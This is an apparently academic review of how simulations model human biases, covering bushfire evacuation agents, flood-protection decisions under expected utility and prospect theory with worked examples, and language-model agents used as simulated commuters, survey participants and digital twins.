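Adam and Gaudou (2017), in *Modelling Human Behaviours in Disasters from Interviews*, used the same statements, along with police evidence about the deaths, to build and run a simulation. They gave each resident objective and subjective values for danger and for the ability to cope with it, instead of programming biases one by one. Residents decide using the subjective values, but the objective values determine what happens to them. Someone who overestimates his ability may therefore stay to fight a fire he can't put out.

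The simulation has 200 residents, each alone in a house, with two shelters and 20 initial fires. The residents are finite-state machines, each always in one of a fixed set of states. They start out unaware of the fires. Once they notice one, they are undecided for a time, and then prepare either to defend the house or to escape. They estimate the danger only from the fires they know about. Those who want to stay underestimate it, and those who want to leave overestimate it, which Adam and Gaudou regard as confirmation bias.

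The table compares the simulated deaths with the findings of Handmer and colleagues, whose categories can overlap.

| | Simulation | 2009 fires |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided (simulation) or sheltering (2009) | 47% | 69% |
| Escaping | 19% | 14% |
| Preparing to defend | 28% | no separate figure |
| Actively defending | 6% | 5% |

Adam and Gaudou consider the results "pretty close", but how close they are depends on how we classify the 28% in the simulation who died while preparing. Many of the real victims made some preparations and then took shelter, which simulated residents can't do. If we count the 28% as sheltering, the simulation has 75% in that category, close to the real 69%. Adam and Gaudou count them as defenders, which gives 34%, twice the 17% they estimate for the real fires. They also calibrated the model by hand to obtain these results, so even a perfect match wouldn't validate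 it.

Their other test compares simulated residents who died with those who survived. Those who died had misjudged both the danger and their own abilities more than the survivors had, which Adam and Gaudou take as support for their explanation of the real deaths. But in a model where people act on their estimates and can die from their mistakes, we would expect this result whatever happened in Victoria.

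The test also doesn't separate bias from ignorance. The first residents to die severely underestimated the danger because they were unaware of it, but someone who hasn't seen or heard of a fire isn't biased. A siren might save him, while a resident who plays down the danger because he wants to stay might ignore the siren. Adam and Gaudou could separate the two causes by comparing three versions of the simulation: the original, one in which wishes don't affect estimates of danger, and one in which residents also know about every fire. They report no such comparison.

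They planned to rebuild the model with BDI agents. Adam, Taillandier and colleagues (2017) compared a finite-state model of the bushfires with a BDI model in *BDI versus FSM agents in social simulations for raising awareness in disasters*. They preferred the BDI model because its agents' behaviour was easier to explain and the model was easier to extend. These are good reasons for choosing BDI in a training game, but they don't show that it predicts real behaviour better.

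### Finding biases after the event

Arnaud and colleagues found at least one possible bias behind every dangerous situation. This may reflect their method more than the residents' thinking. The researchers knew how each situation ended and had roughly a hundred biases to choose from, so at least one would probably fit any bad decision.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested for this problem with 37 physicians. Each read eight medical cases and picked out the biases they saw from a list. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half of the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Arnaud and colleagues acknowledge that their results rest on a subjective interpretation of the testimonies.

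Two of their cases show how flexible such interpretations can be. Alice Barber planned to leave for a shelter only when the power failed, and Arnaud and colleagues conclude that she neglected the probability of a fire. Andrew Berry's family built a bunker although their house had a good sprinkler system, and the bunker saved them when the house burned down. Arnaud and colleagues attribute the decision to build it to neglect of probability too, because the family had supposedly overestimated the risk. The rule can fit both cases because it lowers some probabilities and raises others, depending on how the person feels about the consequences, so it can fit almost any decision unless researchers measure those feelings separately.

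A fairer test would hide the outcome by giving two readers each statement only up to the moment of decision. It would also include statements from people who made similar decisions and came to no harm, and check whether the readers name the same biases. Handmer and colleagues did part of this in their study of the deaths, where two researchers independently classified the first 40 cases and discussed their differences. However, they were recording actions and intentions, which are easier to identify than biases.

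Modellers can also count what people did without naming a bias. Dugdale and Lemiale found mentions of smoke in 89 of the 100 statements. Smoke alone led 24 of these witnesses to look for information and 23 to start carrying out their fire plan, and 10 left before they had seen any flames. Another 14 didn't think the smoke meant danger, because they had seen harmless smoke in earlier years or took it for a controlled burn. A modeller could call this optimism bias, but it could equally be a sensible conclusion from experience. For a simulation of the same fires, it may be enough to know that about one in six of the witnesses who mentioned smoke didn't treat it as a warning. But the modeller would need to know why they didn't in order to predict what happens after a year without harmless smoke.

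### Listing the possible explanations

If several biases fit the same decision, it may be better to list them all than to choose one. In *Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process*, Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues present a program that uses logic to do this. The analyst enters what a person believed, what she could observe, the rules she reasoned by, and what she did. The method assumes that if these statements contradict one another, she must have ignored something, and the program computes what it could have been.

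Suppose a woman believes that it is raining, that it is cold, and that rain in cold weather turns to snow, but she sees no snow outside. She can resolve the contradiction by giving up her belief in the rain, her belief in the cold, the rule about snow, or her trust in what she has just seen. Each is a minimal correction, meaning it removes the contradiction without discarding more than necessary. The analyst then compares the corrections with patterns that represent biases. Ignoring what she sees because she had predicted snow fits the pattern for overconfidence.

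John Benett either disregarded his friend's phone call or took it in but didn't accept that a fire was coming. Disregarding it fits the pattern for overconfidence, because the call contradicted his prediction. It also fits confirmation bias, because he preferred the evidence of the north wind, which supported what he already believed. Fouillard and colleagues admit that their method has trouble separating closely related biases.

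They tested the method on Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots failed to recognise that the plane was in a stall, although the stall alarm rang more than 75 times. For a simplified version of events with four time steps, the program found 903 possible sequences of ignored information. Some matched the official investigation, which suggested that the pilot had mistaken the stall for excessive speed and disregarded the alarm. One of these involved attention bias, commitment to an action that wasn't working, and confirmation bias. Another involved the first two but not confirmation bias, and in it the pilot didn't connect the alarm with a stall, possibly because he had had too little training. Other sequences were absurd, such as one in which a professional pilot forgot every rule for recognising either problem.

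The researchers sorted these sequences by hand, and the program doesn't estimate how likely each one is. They assume that explanations that fit known biases are more plausible, which could lead an analyst to overlook poor training. The method also starts from a known error, so it doesn't remove hindsight. It does let the analyst see the alternatives to her preferred explanation.

Fouillard and colleagues criticise the bushfire algorithms for needing a separate function for each bias. One list has 151 biases, so a complete model would need 151 functions, many of which might overlap. Their later paper, *An incremental diagnosis algorithm of human erroneous decision making* (2023), looks for different kinds of error in separate steps: preferring one piece of information to another, failures of attention or reasoning, and failures of memory. This could help a bushfire modeller distinguish residents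 who heard a warning and rejected it from those who never noticed it, who are the only ones a louder siren would help.

### Newer evacuation models

Recent evacuation models tend to add emotion and incomplete knowledge rather than biases from a list. In *A Cognition-Emotion-Personality Framework for Modeling Human-Like Awareness and Behavior in Emergency Evacuations* (2026), agents can be unsure whether there is an emergency, forget where the exits are, and panic. These changes made evacuations less efficient and led to falls and trampling. Uncertainty should not count as a bias, though, because a person who is unsure whether there is a fire may be judging the evidence correctly. *Modeling Wildfire Evacuation with Embedded Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Zhou and Crooks, 2025) simulates emotions that spread from person to person during a wildfire. *A Bayesian agent-based model and software for wildfire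 safe evacuation planning* (Pishahang, Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues, 2025) combines models of human behaviour, fire and traffic to predict people's chances of getting out safely.

The misjudgements that Adam and Gaudou built into their simulation also appear in other research. According to *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (2026), people who underestimate a wildfire or believe they can defend their property often leave late or not at all. But residents today may not act as they did in 2009. The CFA's *2009 Bushfires Royal Commission final report* page says Victoria revised its policy after the fires to put far more emphasis on leaving early. In research since then, between 26% and 65% of householders have said they plan to leave, compared with about a fifth in 2009. A simulation calibrated to the old testimonies might predict too few cars on the roads out of town.

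## Flood risk: the same households under different decision rules

Arnaud and colleagues never ran their rule for neglect of probability, so they couldn't show how much it would affect a community. In *Integrating Household Risk Mitigation Behavior in Flood Risk Analysis*, Haer, Botzen and colleagues (2017) gave the same simulated households three different decision rules in turn and compared the flood damage under each.

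The households live in Heijplaat, a neighbourhood of Rotterdam that lies outside the embankments protecting most of the city. The ground is raised, but an extreme flood can still reach the houses. The model runs in monthly steps for 100 years, while the sea rises by 10.5 millimetres a year. Households can pay in advance to limit their losses from a possible flood, either with insurance, which they can cancel in any month, or with water barriers, which last about 20 years. The barriers reduce flood damage by 70% in water up to a metre deep and have no effect in deeper water.

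### Expected utility and prospect theory

Under expected utility theory, a household works out how satisfied it would be with each possible outcome, weights this by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results:

expected utility = Σ_i p_i × U(x_i)

Here p_i is the probability of outcome *i*, x_i is the wealth the household would have left, and U is the utility of that wealth. Haer and colleagues use U(x) = ln x, which makes households slightly risk averse. For a household with €200,000, losing €50,000 reduces utility about 5.6 times as much as losing €10,000.

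Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose between risks. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the version that most modellers use. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which in the flood model is the household's initial wealth. The value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

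The exponent of 0.88 means that each extra euro matters a little less than the one before, so losing €50,000 is only about 4.1 times as bad as losing €10,000. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

People also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

For losses, δ is 0.69. (For gains it is 0.61.)

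| Probability of a loss | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 0.8% | 4.0% | 17% | 45% | 77% |

So people give rare losses too much weight and likely ones too little.

### A barrier against a 1-in-100 flood

Suppose Anna owns a house worth €200,000, which is all her wealth. Each year there is a 1% chance of a flood that would do €50,000 of damage. A barrier would cost her €500 a year and reduce the damage to €15,000. (These numbers are invented.) On average the barrier saves her €350 a year, which is €150 less than it costs.

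Under expected utility, she compares

- without the barrier: 0.99 × ln 200,000 + 0.01 × ln 150,000
- with the barrier: 0.99 × ln 199,500 + 0.01 × ln 184,500

Under prospect theory, the flood gets a weight of 0.0397. When all the outcomes are losses, the weights add up to 1, so the outcome without a flood gets 0.9603. She compares

- without the barrier: −2.25 × 0.0397 × 50,000^0.88
- with the barrier: −2.25 × (0.9603 × 500^0.88 + 0.0397 × 15,500^0.88)

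The table expresses each result as the certain loss that Anna would find equally bad, so that the results can be compared. It also shows the results if her choices follow only one part of prospect theory.

| Decision rule | Doing nothing | Buying the barrier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | €575 | €656 | Nothing |
| Prospect theory | €1,277 | €960 | Barrier |
| Value function only, with true probabilities | €267 | €612 | Nothing |
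| Decision weights only, with losses counted in euros | €1,984 | €1,095 | Barrier |

Anna would pay at most about €420 a year for the barrier under expected utility and about €800 under prospect theory. The decision weights account for the whole increase. The curve of the value function reduces the amount she would pay, because it makes a large loss seem less bad compared with a small, certain payment.

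Loss aversion has no effect here. The barrier's cost and the flood damage are both losses, so the 2.25 multiplies both and cancels out. Haer and colleagues drew a separate loss-aversion value for each household from a bell curve with an average of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1, but this variation can't change any choice as long as the value is positive. About 1% of draws would be negative, and those households would prefer the larger loss unless the program excludes them. Loss aversion would matter if Anna took the flood damage as her reference point and saw the barrier as a way to gain €35,000, because only the barrier's cost would then count as a loss.

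### After a flood

The third decision rule adds a form of availability, in which households recall floods easily just after one has happened and less easily as the years pass.

Each household has a risk perception between 0 and 1. At 0 it believes floods are ten times less likely than they are, at 0.5 it is accurate, and at 1 it believes they are ten times more likely. Every month it updates this perception with a simplified version of Bayesian updating:

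new perception = (a × old perception + b × experience + c × neighbour's perception + d × media) / (a + b + c + d)

If a flood at least half a metre deep reaches the house, experience is 1 and has ten times the weight of the old perception (b = 1, a = 0.1). In a month without a flood, experience is 0 and has a small weight (b = 0.04, a = 1).

Suppose Anna starts with a perception of 0 and no news or conversations influence her. A deep flood raises her perception to 1/1.1, or 0.91, and it then falls by about 4% a month. For the table, we assume that she multiplies the true probability by 10^(2 × perception − 1), which fits the three values above, and then applies the decision weights.

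| | Perceived yearly probability | Decision weight | Would she buy the barrier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 0.1% | 0.8% | No |
| Just after | 6.6% | 13.2% | Yes |
| 1 year later | 1.4% | 4.9% | Yes |
| 2 years later | 0.5% | 2.5% | No |
| 4 years later | 0.2% | 1.3% | No |
| 6 years later | 0.1% | 1.0% | No |

Before the flood, Anna's two errors nearly cancel. She believes a flood is a tenth as likely as it is, but gives that probability about eight times too much weight. She therefore treats the 1% risk as nearly 1% and turns the barrier down, as she would under expected utility. Just after the flood, both errors make her more inclined to buy, and a city that wants people like Anna to install barriers has about two years to persuade them.

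American insurance data show a similar pattern. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that the number of people with flood insurance jumps in the year after a flood and then steadily falls back to its earlier level. The increase was a third as large in communities that weren't flooded but watched the same television stations, so news coverage seems to matter as well as experience. Insurance is a useful measure of perceived risk because the government programme offers it everywhere and its price barely changes after a flood (American Economic Association, 2016). *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* puts the increase at 7% in the year after a disaster declaration and finds that it disappears within five years. A place with 1,000 policies would gain only about 70, so most people don't react as strongly as Anna.

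Gallagher's results fit a model in which people learn from past floods but forget them or have incomplete information about them. The return to earlier levels therefore doesn't prove that individuals forget, since people who have just moved to a town may never have heard about its last flood. A modeller who wants to know whether to remind long-time residents or inform new ones would need to follow individual households.

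### Damage under the three rules

Haer and colleagues ran each rule 100 times and compared the expected yearly flood damage with the damage when nobody protects their house. By 2100, households using expected utility had reduced the damage by 19%. Under both versions of prospect theory, more households bought barriers, and the damage fell by 41% to 56%. A planner who assumed expected utility would therefore overestimate future damage by roughly 40% to 90% if one of the other rules were correct.

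Changing risk perceptions made less difference than the decision weights. Households whose perceptions faded bought fewer barriers than those with constant, accurate perceptions, so they suffered more damage, but less than households following expected utility. By the end of the century, the two versions of prospect theory gave almost the same result because floods had become frequent enough to keep people worried. Changing perceptions had more effect on when households bought barriers. In a single run with only a few floods, households bought few barriers until a flood came and then many at once, as researchers have observed in Germany.

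In some runs, an insurer gave households with barriers a discount on their premium. The discount reduced damage by a further 29% under expected utility, bringing damage within the range of the other rules. It had less effect under prospect theory because many households already had barriers. The choice of rule therefore matters most when simulating a city that offers no incentives. de Ruig, Haer and colleagues (2023) also found that a premium discount led more homeowners to flood-proof their houses, in a model whose behavioural part they checked against empirical data.

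As households talked more about floods, damage first fell because accurate information spread, then rose again because fading concern spread too. In *FRAMe*, a 2025 model of the Mekong basin, households update their perception of risk after talking to others only when the others perceive a higher risk. Conversation can therefore raise concern but not lower it, so the model could not reproduce the later rise in damage.

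The comparison lacks a version in which households maximise expected utility but their risk perceptions change. Expected utility doesn't require accurate beliefs, since people can maximise it using their own estimates of probability and damage, as *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* points out. The missing version would show how much of the rush after a flood comes from perceptions alone. *A coupled agent-based model for France for simulating adaptation and migration decisions* combines expected utility with perceptions that change after floods, but it covers a different coast and also lets people move away, so its results can't replace the missing version.

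### Where the numbers came from

None of the behavioural numbers come from people in Heijplaat. The values of 0.88, 2.25 and 0.69 are medians from an experiment in which 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. Tversky and Kahneman report that their formula for decision weights works reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%. A 1-in-100 flood is outside that range, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

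Haer and colleagues based the factor of ten on a comparison of Dutch households' beliefs with the true probabilities. They chose a rate of fading that returns perceptions to normal in four to six years, as earlier studies had found. Doubling that rate increased damage, especially where people got little information from the media. The rules for conversation and media come from a general model of how opinions about risk spread.

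Decision weights alone seem to describe real behaviour poorly. If Anna uses the true probabilities and follows prospect theory, she buys a barrier without waiting for a flood, yet few houses in Heijplaat have any protection. Haer and colleagues attribute this to residents' lack of knowledge and the absence of incentives or legal requirements. *Understanding the role of home equity in flood insurance demand* reports that millions of flood-prone properties in the United States are uninsured, although the government has historically subsidised premiums. People who overweighted the risk of a flood should find such insurance good value.

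### A survey that points the other way

In *Uncertainty in boundedly rational household adaptation to environmental shocks*, Taberna, Filatova and colleagues (2023) modelled the Miami region with 3,000 households and 250 firms. They used a survey of 965 people in Florida to set the households' behaviour. Households can wet-proof their homes (limit the damage when water gets in), dry-proof them (keep the water out) or raise the building.

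Rational households adopt a measure once it is worth the money and they can afford it. The survey-based households follow protection motivation theory, which holds that people protect themselves if they feel threatened and believe they can do something about it. Their decisions depend on worry, past floods, what others expect of them, and confidence that the measure works and that they can carry it out. The table shows how many percentage points lower adoption was than when the same households decided rationally.

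| Households | Wet-proofing | Dry-proofing | Raising the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with different incomes and expected damage | 3–4 | 3–4 | 22 |
| Survey-based, all identical | 14 | 16 | 40 |
| Survey-based, all different | 25 | 28 | 40 |

Differences in income and expected damage mainly affected whether households raised their houses, which is expensive. The survey-based rule affected whether they took any of the three protective measures. After households had adapted, 19–22% of the potential damage remained under this rule, compared with 3–4% under the rational rule.

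Households that depart from the rational rule protect their homes more in Rotterdam and less in Miami, partly because the two teams included different departures. Prospect theory gives rare floods more weight, which encourages protection, while a lack of worry or confidence discourages it. The cost of protection matters too. In Miami, rational households adopt wet- and dry-proofing immediately, so a departure can do little except reduce adoption. In Heijplaat, few rational households think a barrier is worth buying, so a bias could increase the number considerably. We can't conclude from either result whether biased households in general are better or worse protected.

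Running both rules in the same town would help, but only with data on how residents behave. Ghoreishi and Lindenschmidt (2024), in *Unlocking effective ice-jam risk management*, compare rational choice with protection motivation in Fort McMurray, a Canadian town where river ice causes floods. They drew the weights for worry, confidence and the other factors from assumed distributions instead of asking residents, so the comparison can show which factors the model is sensitive to, but not which rule describes the town. *Flood-ABM*, from 2025, combines four decision theories in one model, which makes it harder to see what each contributes.

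A simpler approach is to keep expected utility and change the households' beliefs. In *Flood insurance is a driver of population growth in European floodplains*, households on average multiply the probability of a flood by 5 and the damage by 0.8, based on empirical findings. Together, these factors quadruple the expected loss, however likely the flood is. Tversky and Kahneman's decision weight also roughly quadruples the probability of a 1-in-100 flood, but it multiplies the probability of a 1-in-10 flood by only 1.7. The two methods are therefore not equivalent if floods are expected to become more common.

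### Flood risk in house prices

House prices provide a way to check behaviour without relying on what people say in surveys. In *Urban housing markets under flood risk*, Mutlu and Filatova (2026) simulate a market of 3,000 homes in the Dutch province of Limburg, 30% of them in flood-prone areas. Buyers reduce the value they place on a home by the flood damage they expect. The table shows how much cheaper flood-prone homes were after 30 years, with a 1-in-50 chance of a flood each year.

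| Buyers per seller | Beliefs about flood risk | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accurate | 30.9% |
| 2 | Accurate | 24.0% |
| 2 | Too low, especially far from the river | 15.4% |
| 2 | As above, with a further underestimate that varies between buyers | 8.7% |

Only the version with both misperceptions matches the 7–12% discount that real sales from 1995 to 2020 suggest. Mutlu and Filatova regard this version as the closest to the current Dutch market. However, they chose the strength of the misperceptions themselves, and the direction is the opposite of that in the European model, whose households overestimate the probability of a flood.

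Better flood protection could explain the small discount equally well. After floods in 1993 and 1995, Limburg adopted a protection standard of 1 in 250 years. By the model's figures, a buyer who judges the risk correctly and plans to stay 17 years expects to lose about 4.9% of the home's price if floods come once in 50 years, but only 1.1% at the new standard. A buyer with both misperceptions and average values for bias and distance from the river expects to lose 0.8% at the old risk. Correctly informed buyers might therefore pay nearly as much under the new standard as misinformed buyers would at the old risk. Mutlu and Filatova simulated the 1-in-250 standard only with misperceptions, and the discount fell to 4.3%, below the real range.

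Modellers could run the same market with the new standard and accurate beliefs. Sales after a flood elsewhere in the country would also help test whether buyers had been underestimating the risk. If they had, the discount on flood-prone homes should grow for a few years and then shrink as buyers forget. If they had judged the defences correctly, the discount should hardly change.

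## Language models as simulated people

The simulated households in the flood models all follow formulas that a modeller wrote. A newer method uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The modeller describes a person in ordinary words and asks the model what that person would do. If these models have picked up human biases from their training text, the modeller may not need to choose biases from a list.

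### From a description to a choice

A language-model agent is a simulated person whose choices come from prompting a large language model. The prompt usually has three parts:

1. The profile describes the person. For example, Lena is 34, lives four kilometres from her office and has driven to work for years.
2. The situation describes the options. On a dry morning, the drive takes 12 minutes and the bicycle ride 16.
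3. The request asks for a choice in a fixed form, such as the single word "car" or "bicycle".

The language model gives each possible answer a probability, and the program picks an answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the more probable answers. Suppose "car" has a probability of 60%. At a temperature of 1, about 60 out of 100 identical Lenas drive. At 0.25 about 84 do, and at 0 all of them do. A modeller can therefore make a slight preference unanimous by lowering the temperature, without changing the prompt.

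This prompt doesn't mention any bias, so if Lena keeps driving when cycling would suit her better, the model may be reflecting how people write about commuting. But a biased answer may also appear because the modeller asked for it in the profile, or because the question resembles a famous experiment whose results are in the training text. In either of those cases, the answer wouldn't help us predict how Lena will respond to a new cycle lane.

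### Steady and risky routes

In *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026), Han, Ma and colleagues simulated 3,000 travellers with OpenAI's GPT-5. They wrote ten profiles, from a retired worker on the way to hospital to a video blogger, and created 300 agents from each. The agents chose between two routes with the same average travel time, but route A's time varied less. In five cases they had 45 minutes, and both routes would get them there early or just in time. In the other five they had 30 minutes and would arrive on time at best.

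On average, 66% of agents chose the steady route when they could only be early, and 41% did when they could only be late. Prospect theory predicts this switch from avoiding risk over gains to taking risks over losses. Han and colleagues fitted the theory's value function to the choices and got parameter values close to those from an earlier route-choice experiment with people.

| | Agents | People |
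|---|---|---|
| Exponent for gains | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Exponent for losses | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Loss aversion | 1.43 | 1.51 |

The agents' numbers predicted the choices in that experiment slightly better than the people's own numbers. Han and colleagues conclude that language models can reproduce human biases without being given prospect theory's parameters.

The prompts describe each agent's attitude to risk and how to act on it, although they contain no parameters. The retired worker's prompt includes the words "tend to choose a highly stable travel path". The student's prompt describes a tendency to choose routes that save time even if they are less certain. When the agents could only be early, the retired worker, the parent and the business manager took the steady route every time, and the student and the blogger never did. The 66% therefore depends largely on which profiles the researchers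 wrote. If they had replaced the parent and the manager with two more agents like the student, it would have been 46%.

The switch between early and late arrivals is better evidence, because the prompts contain no instruction to produce it. But in every case where agents could be late but not early, the risky route also had the better chance of being on time.

| On time by steady route | On time by risky route | Agents choosing steady route |
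|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 48% |
| 50% | 70% | 48% |
| 30% | 55% | 47% |
| 15% | 45% | 36% |
| 0% | 30% | 25% |

Four of the five cautious profiles stress punctuality. An agent that wants to be on time should take the risky route here, regardless of its attitude to losses. The student and the blogger moved the other way, from never taking the steady route to taking it 12% and 14% of the time. Prospect theory doesn't predict that, but their instruction to save time might explain it, because in most of these cases the risky route's best time was no shorter than the steady route's.

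The loss-aversion figure is also hard to interpret. None of the ten cases mixes early and late arrivals, so loss aversion multiplies the values of both routes, as it did with Anna's flood barrier. In the formula that Han and colleagues fitted, higher loss aversion only makes agents choose the better route more consistently.

Han and colleagues could make this a fairer test by removing the risk attitudes from the profiles and giving both routes the same chance of an on-time arrival. If agents still took more risks when they were going to be late, the bias would have appeared without prompting.

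### One persona in four language models

*CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) tested whether a profile has the same effect in different language models. It adapted Tversky and Kahneman's "Asian disease" problem, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Saving 200 of them is the same as letting 400 die, but people tend to prefer a safe option when they read about lives saved and to gamble when they read about deaths. This change in response to different wordings of the same facts is called a framing effect.

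The agents in the pilot saw two descriptions of the same program side by side, one saving 200 of 600 people and the other resulting in 400 deaths, and rated which they preferred. This measures the appeal of positive wording, not willingness to gamble. An agent with no preference may have noticed that the two descriptions are equivalent.

Liu and colleagues used three profiles: a pharmacy shopkeeper called John Lin, the same man as an economics professor, and a blank profile. They asked each agent 15 versions of the question, ten times each, for a total of 150 answers per profile in each language model. Mistral 7B strongly preferred the positive wording, while Gemma2 9B was closer to neutral. Earlier research suggests that economists should be less susceptible to framing than other people, but only GPT-4o Mini, of the four models, behaved as the researchers expected. In DeepSeek-v3, the professor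 was more susceptible than the shopkeeper.

The 150 answers are weaker evidence than answers from 150 people would be, because they came from repeating 15 questions at a temperature of 0.25. No people answered this version of the problem, so the pilot shows that the language models disagree but not which is closest to human behaviour.

### Turning a bias up and down

CoBRA itself is a toolkit for giving agents a bias of a chosen strength. It measures four biases with two classic experiments each.

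| Bias | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Trusting authority | Milgram's obedience study; the Stanford prison experiment |
| Following the majority | Asch's study of conformity; hotel guests reusing towels |
| Confirmation bias | Wason's card puzzle; articles for and against the death penalty |
| Framing | The disease problem; a choice about insurance |

Each question has five answers, scored from 4 (most biased) to 0 (least biased). The bias index is the average score, weighted by how likely the agent is to give each answer. If the probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5%, the index is 4×0.4 + 3×0.3 + 2×0.2 + 1×0.05 = 2.95. An agent that answers at random scores 2, so a score near 2 may reflect random answers rather than moderate bias.

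A researcher then adjusts the agent until it reaches the index she wants. CoBRA offers three ways of doing this:

- **Changing the prompt:** she tells the agent to act with, say, 60% authority bias, where 0% means never trusting authority figures and 100% means always trusting them.
- **Changing the activations:** these are the numbers that the language model computes while it processes text. The toolkit compares them under biased and unbiased instructions, finds the main direction in which they differ, and adds a multiple of that difference while the agent answers.
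- **Changing the weights:** these are the numbers that the language model learned in training. The toolkit trains one copy on biased answers and one on unbiased answers, and adds a multiple of the difference between them to the original.

Liu and colleagues used one experiment to set the strength of a bias and another experiment on the same bias to measure it. Four small open models then gave more similar answers than without adjustment. Prompts produced the widest range of behaviour, about 2.6 points on the index compared with roughly 2 for the other methods, but also the most sudden jumps. Confirmation bias was the hardest to control. In Wason's puzzle, the average rank correlation between the setting and the measured bias was only 0.43 to 0.75, depending on the method, so a higher setting didn't reliably make agents more biased.

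The toolkit also worked outside multiple-choice questions. Agents with a stronger tendency to follow the majority wrote gloomier posts after reading other people's gloomy posts. Agents that were just told they had "no", "little", "some" or "much" of this bias hardly differed from one another.

CoBRA doesn't provide the bias index of real commuters, so a modeller would first have to measure it by giving people the same questions she gives the model. She would still be choosing a bias from a list and setting its strength, as she would with a formula.

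### The same choice for people and agents

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, had 1,100 people chat with a chatbot and then make a choice, such as between teaching jobs at two colleges. Participants showed status quo bias in the college problem, where 70% chose College A when the problem described it as their current employer and 53% chose it when the problem described College B that way.

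The researchers then made an agent for each participant from the person's demographic details and the chat up to the decision. They gave some agents minimal instructions, told some to answer naturally, and told others to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases". The table gives the size of the bias after a simple chat as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two percentages on a scale from 0 to about 3.14.

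| Choice | People | GPT-4.1, minimal instructions | GPT-4.1, told to answer naturally | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road safety budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| College job | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

Pilli and Nallur write that the agents reproduced human biases "with precision", which they measure by checking whether a bias appears in the same problems for agents as for people. Agents given either of the first two sets of instructions scored perfectly on this measure. But an effect of 2.78 means, for example, that 99% of agents choose a job when they already have it and 1% choose it when they would have to move to it. A modeller who used these agents to predict how many people change jobs would be badly wrong.

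The exaggeration may be partly due to the temperature, which Pilli and Nallur set to 0. At that setting, any leaning the agents share becomes near-unanimity. Running the agents again at a temperature of 1 would show how much of the exaggeration remains.

The newer GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1. Its precision was 0% with minimal instructions and 50% when it had to answer naturally. It was also worse at predicting individuals, with at most 62% precision compared with 69% for GPT-4.1. Even GPT-4.1's predictions seem to have depended little on the individual, because they were almost as good when the researchers replaced the participant's side of the chat with random text.

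### Model citizens in Berlin

Lämmer, Colley and Ebel (2026), in *GTA*, simulated about 36,000 Berliners with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The agents planned their days and chose how to make each trip. Their shares of walking, cycling, driving and public transport differed from those in a travel survey, with a root mean square error of about 4 percentage points.

This is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt describes Berliners as typically walking for trips under 1 kilometre, cycling for 1 to 5, and taking public transport for longer ones. It also includes eight example trips that together "reflect a typical Berlin modal split".

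| | Survey | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 34% | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| Walking | 27% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Public transport | 25% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Bicycle | 15% | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |

Copying the proportions in the examples would give an error of about 2.4 points, less than the simulation's. When Lämmer and colleagues removed the examples, the simulation's error rose to about 7 points, and when they switched the language model to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose to about 12. A useful test would be to put wrong mode shares in the prompt. If the agents followed them, the match with the survey would be weak evidence that they simulate people well.

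The agents also behaved too well: whatever their background, they cycled often, lived healthily and rarely went out at night. Retired agents, for example, cycled on many trips for which real retired people walk or take public transport. Lämmer and colleagues call this "role model behavior" and suggest that it reflects the training text.

In the GAMA commuting simulator, too many agents cycled until the team added biases, so a modeller might want to make the Berlin agents overestimate cycling times too. That could correct the number of cyclists without fixing the cause of the error. If the agents cycle because the language model tends to produce admirable behaviour, they may also be too willing to give up their cars when a city asks them to.

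### Copies of real people

A digital twin is an agent that copies a particular person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, tested such twins. Gupta (2026) covers the study in the Science News article *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), the researchers gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people, including their test results and financial decisions. The twins and the people then answered 164 new questions.

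| Information about the person | Accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| None | 0.734 |
| Random answers | 0.629 |

Many people give similar answers, so accuracy is high even without information about the individual. A better test of a twin is whether it differs from other twins in the way its original differs from other people. The correlation between twins and originals was 0.197, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

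InternetUA also reports that the twins were more rational than the people they simulated on logical traps and factual questions. They copied irrational behaviour only when a question drew on classic studies in the training text. If so, agents will show biases most reliably in the problems psychologists have published most about. The college job problem that Pilli and Nallur used comes from a well-known 1980s study, so the strong bias their agents showed may not carry over to an unfamiliar choice about a bus line.

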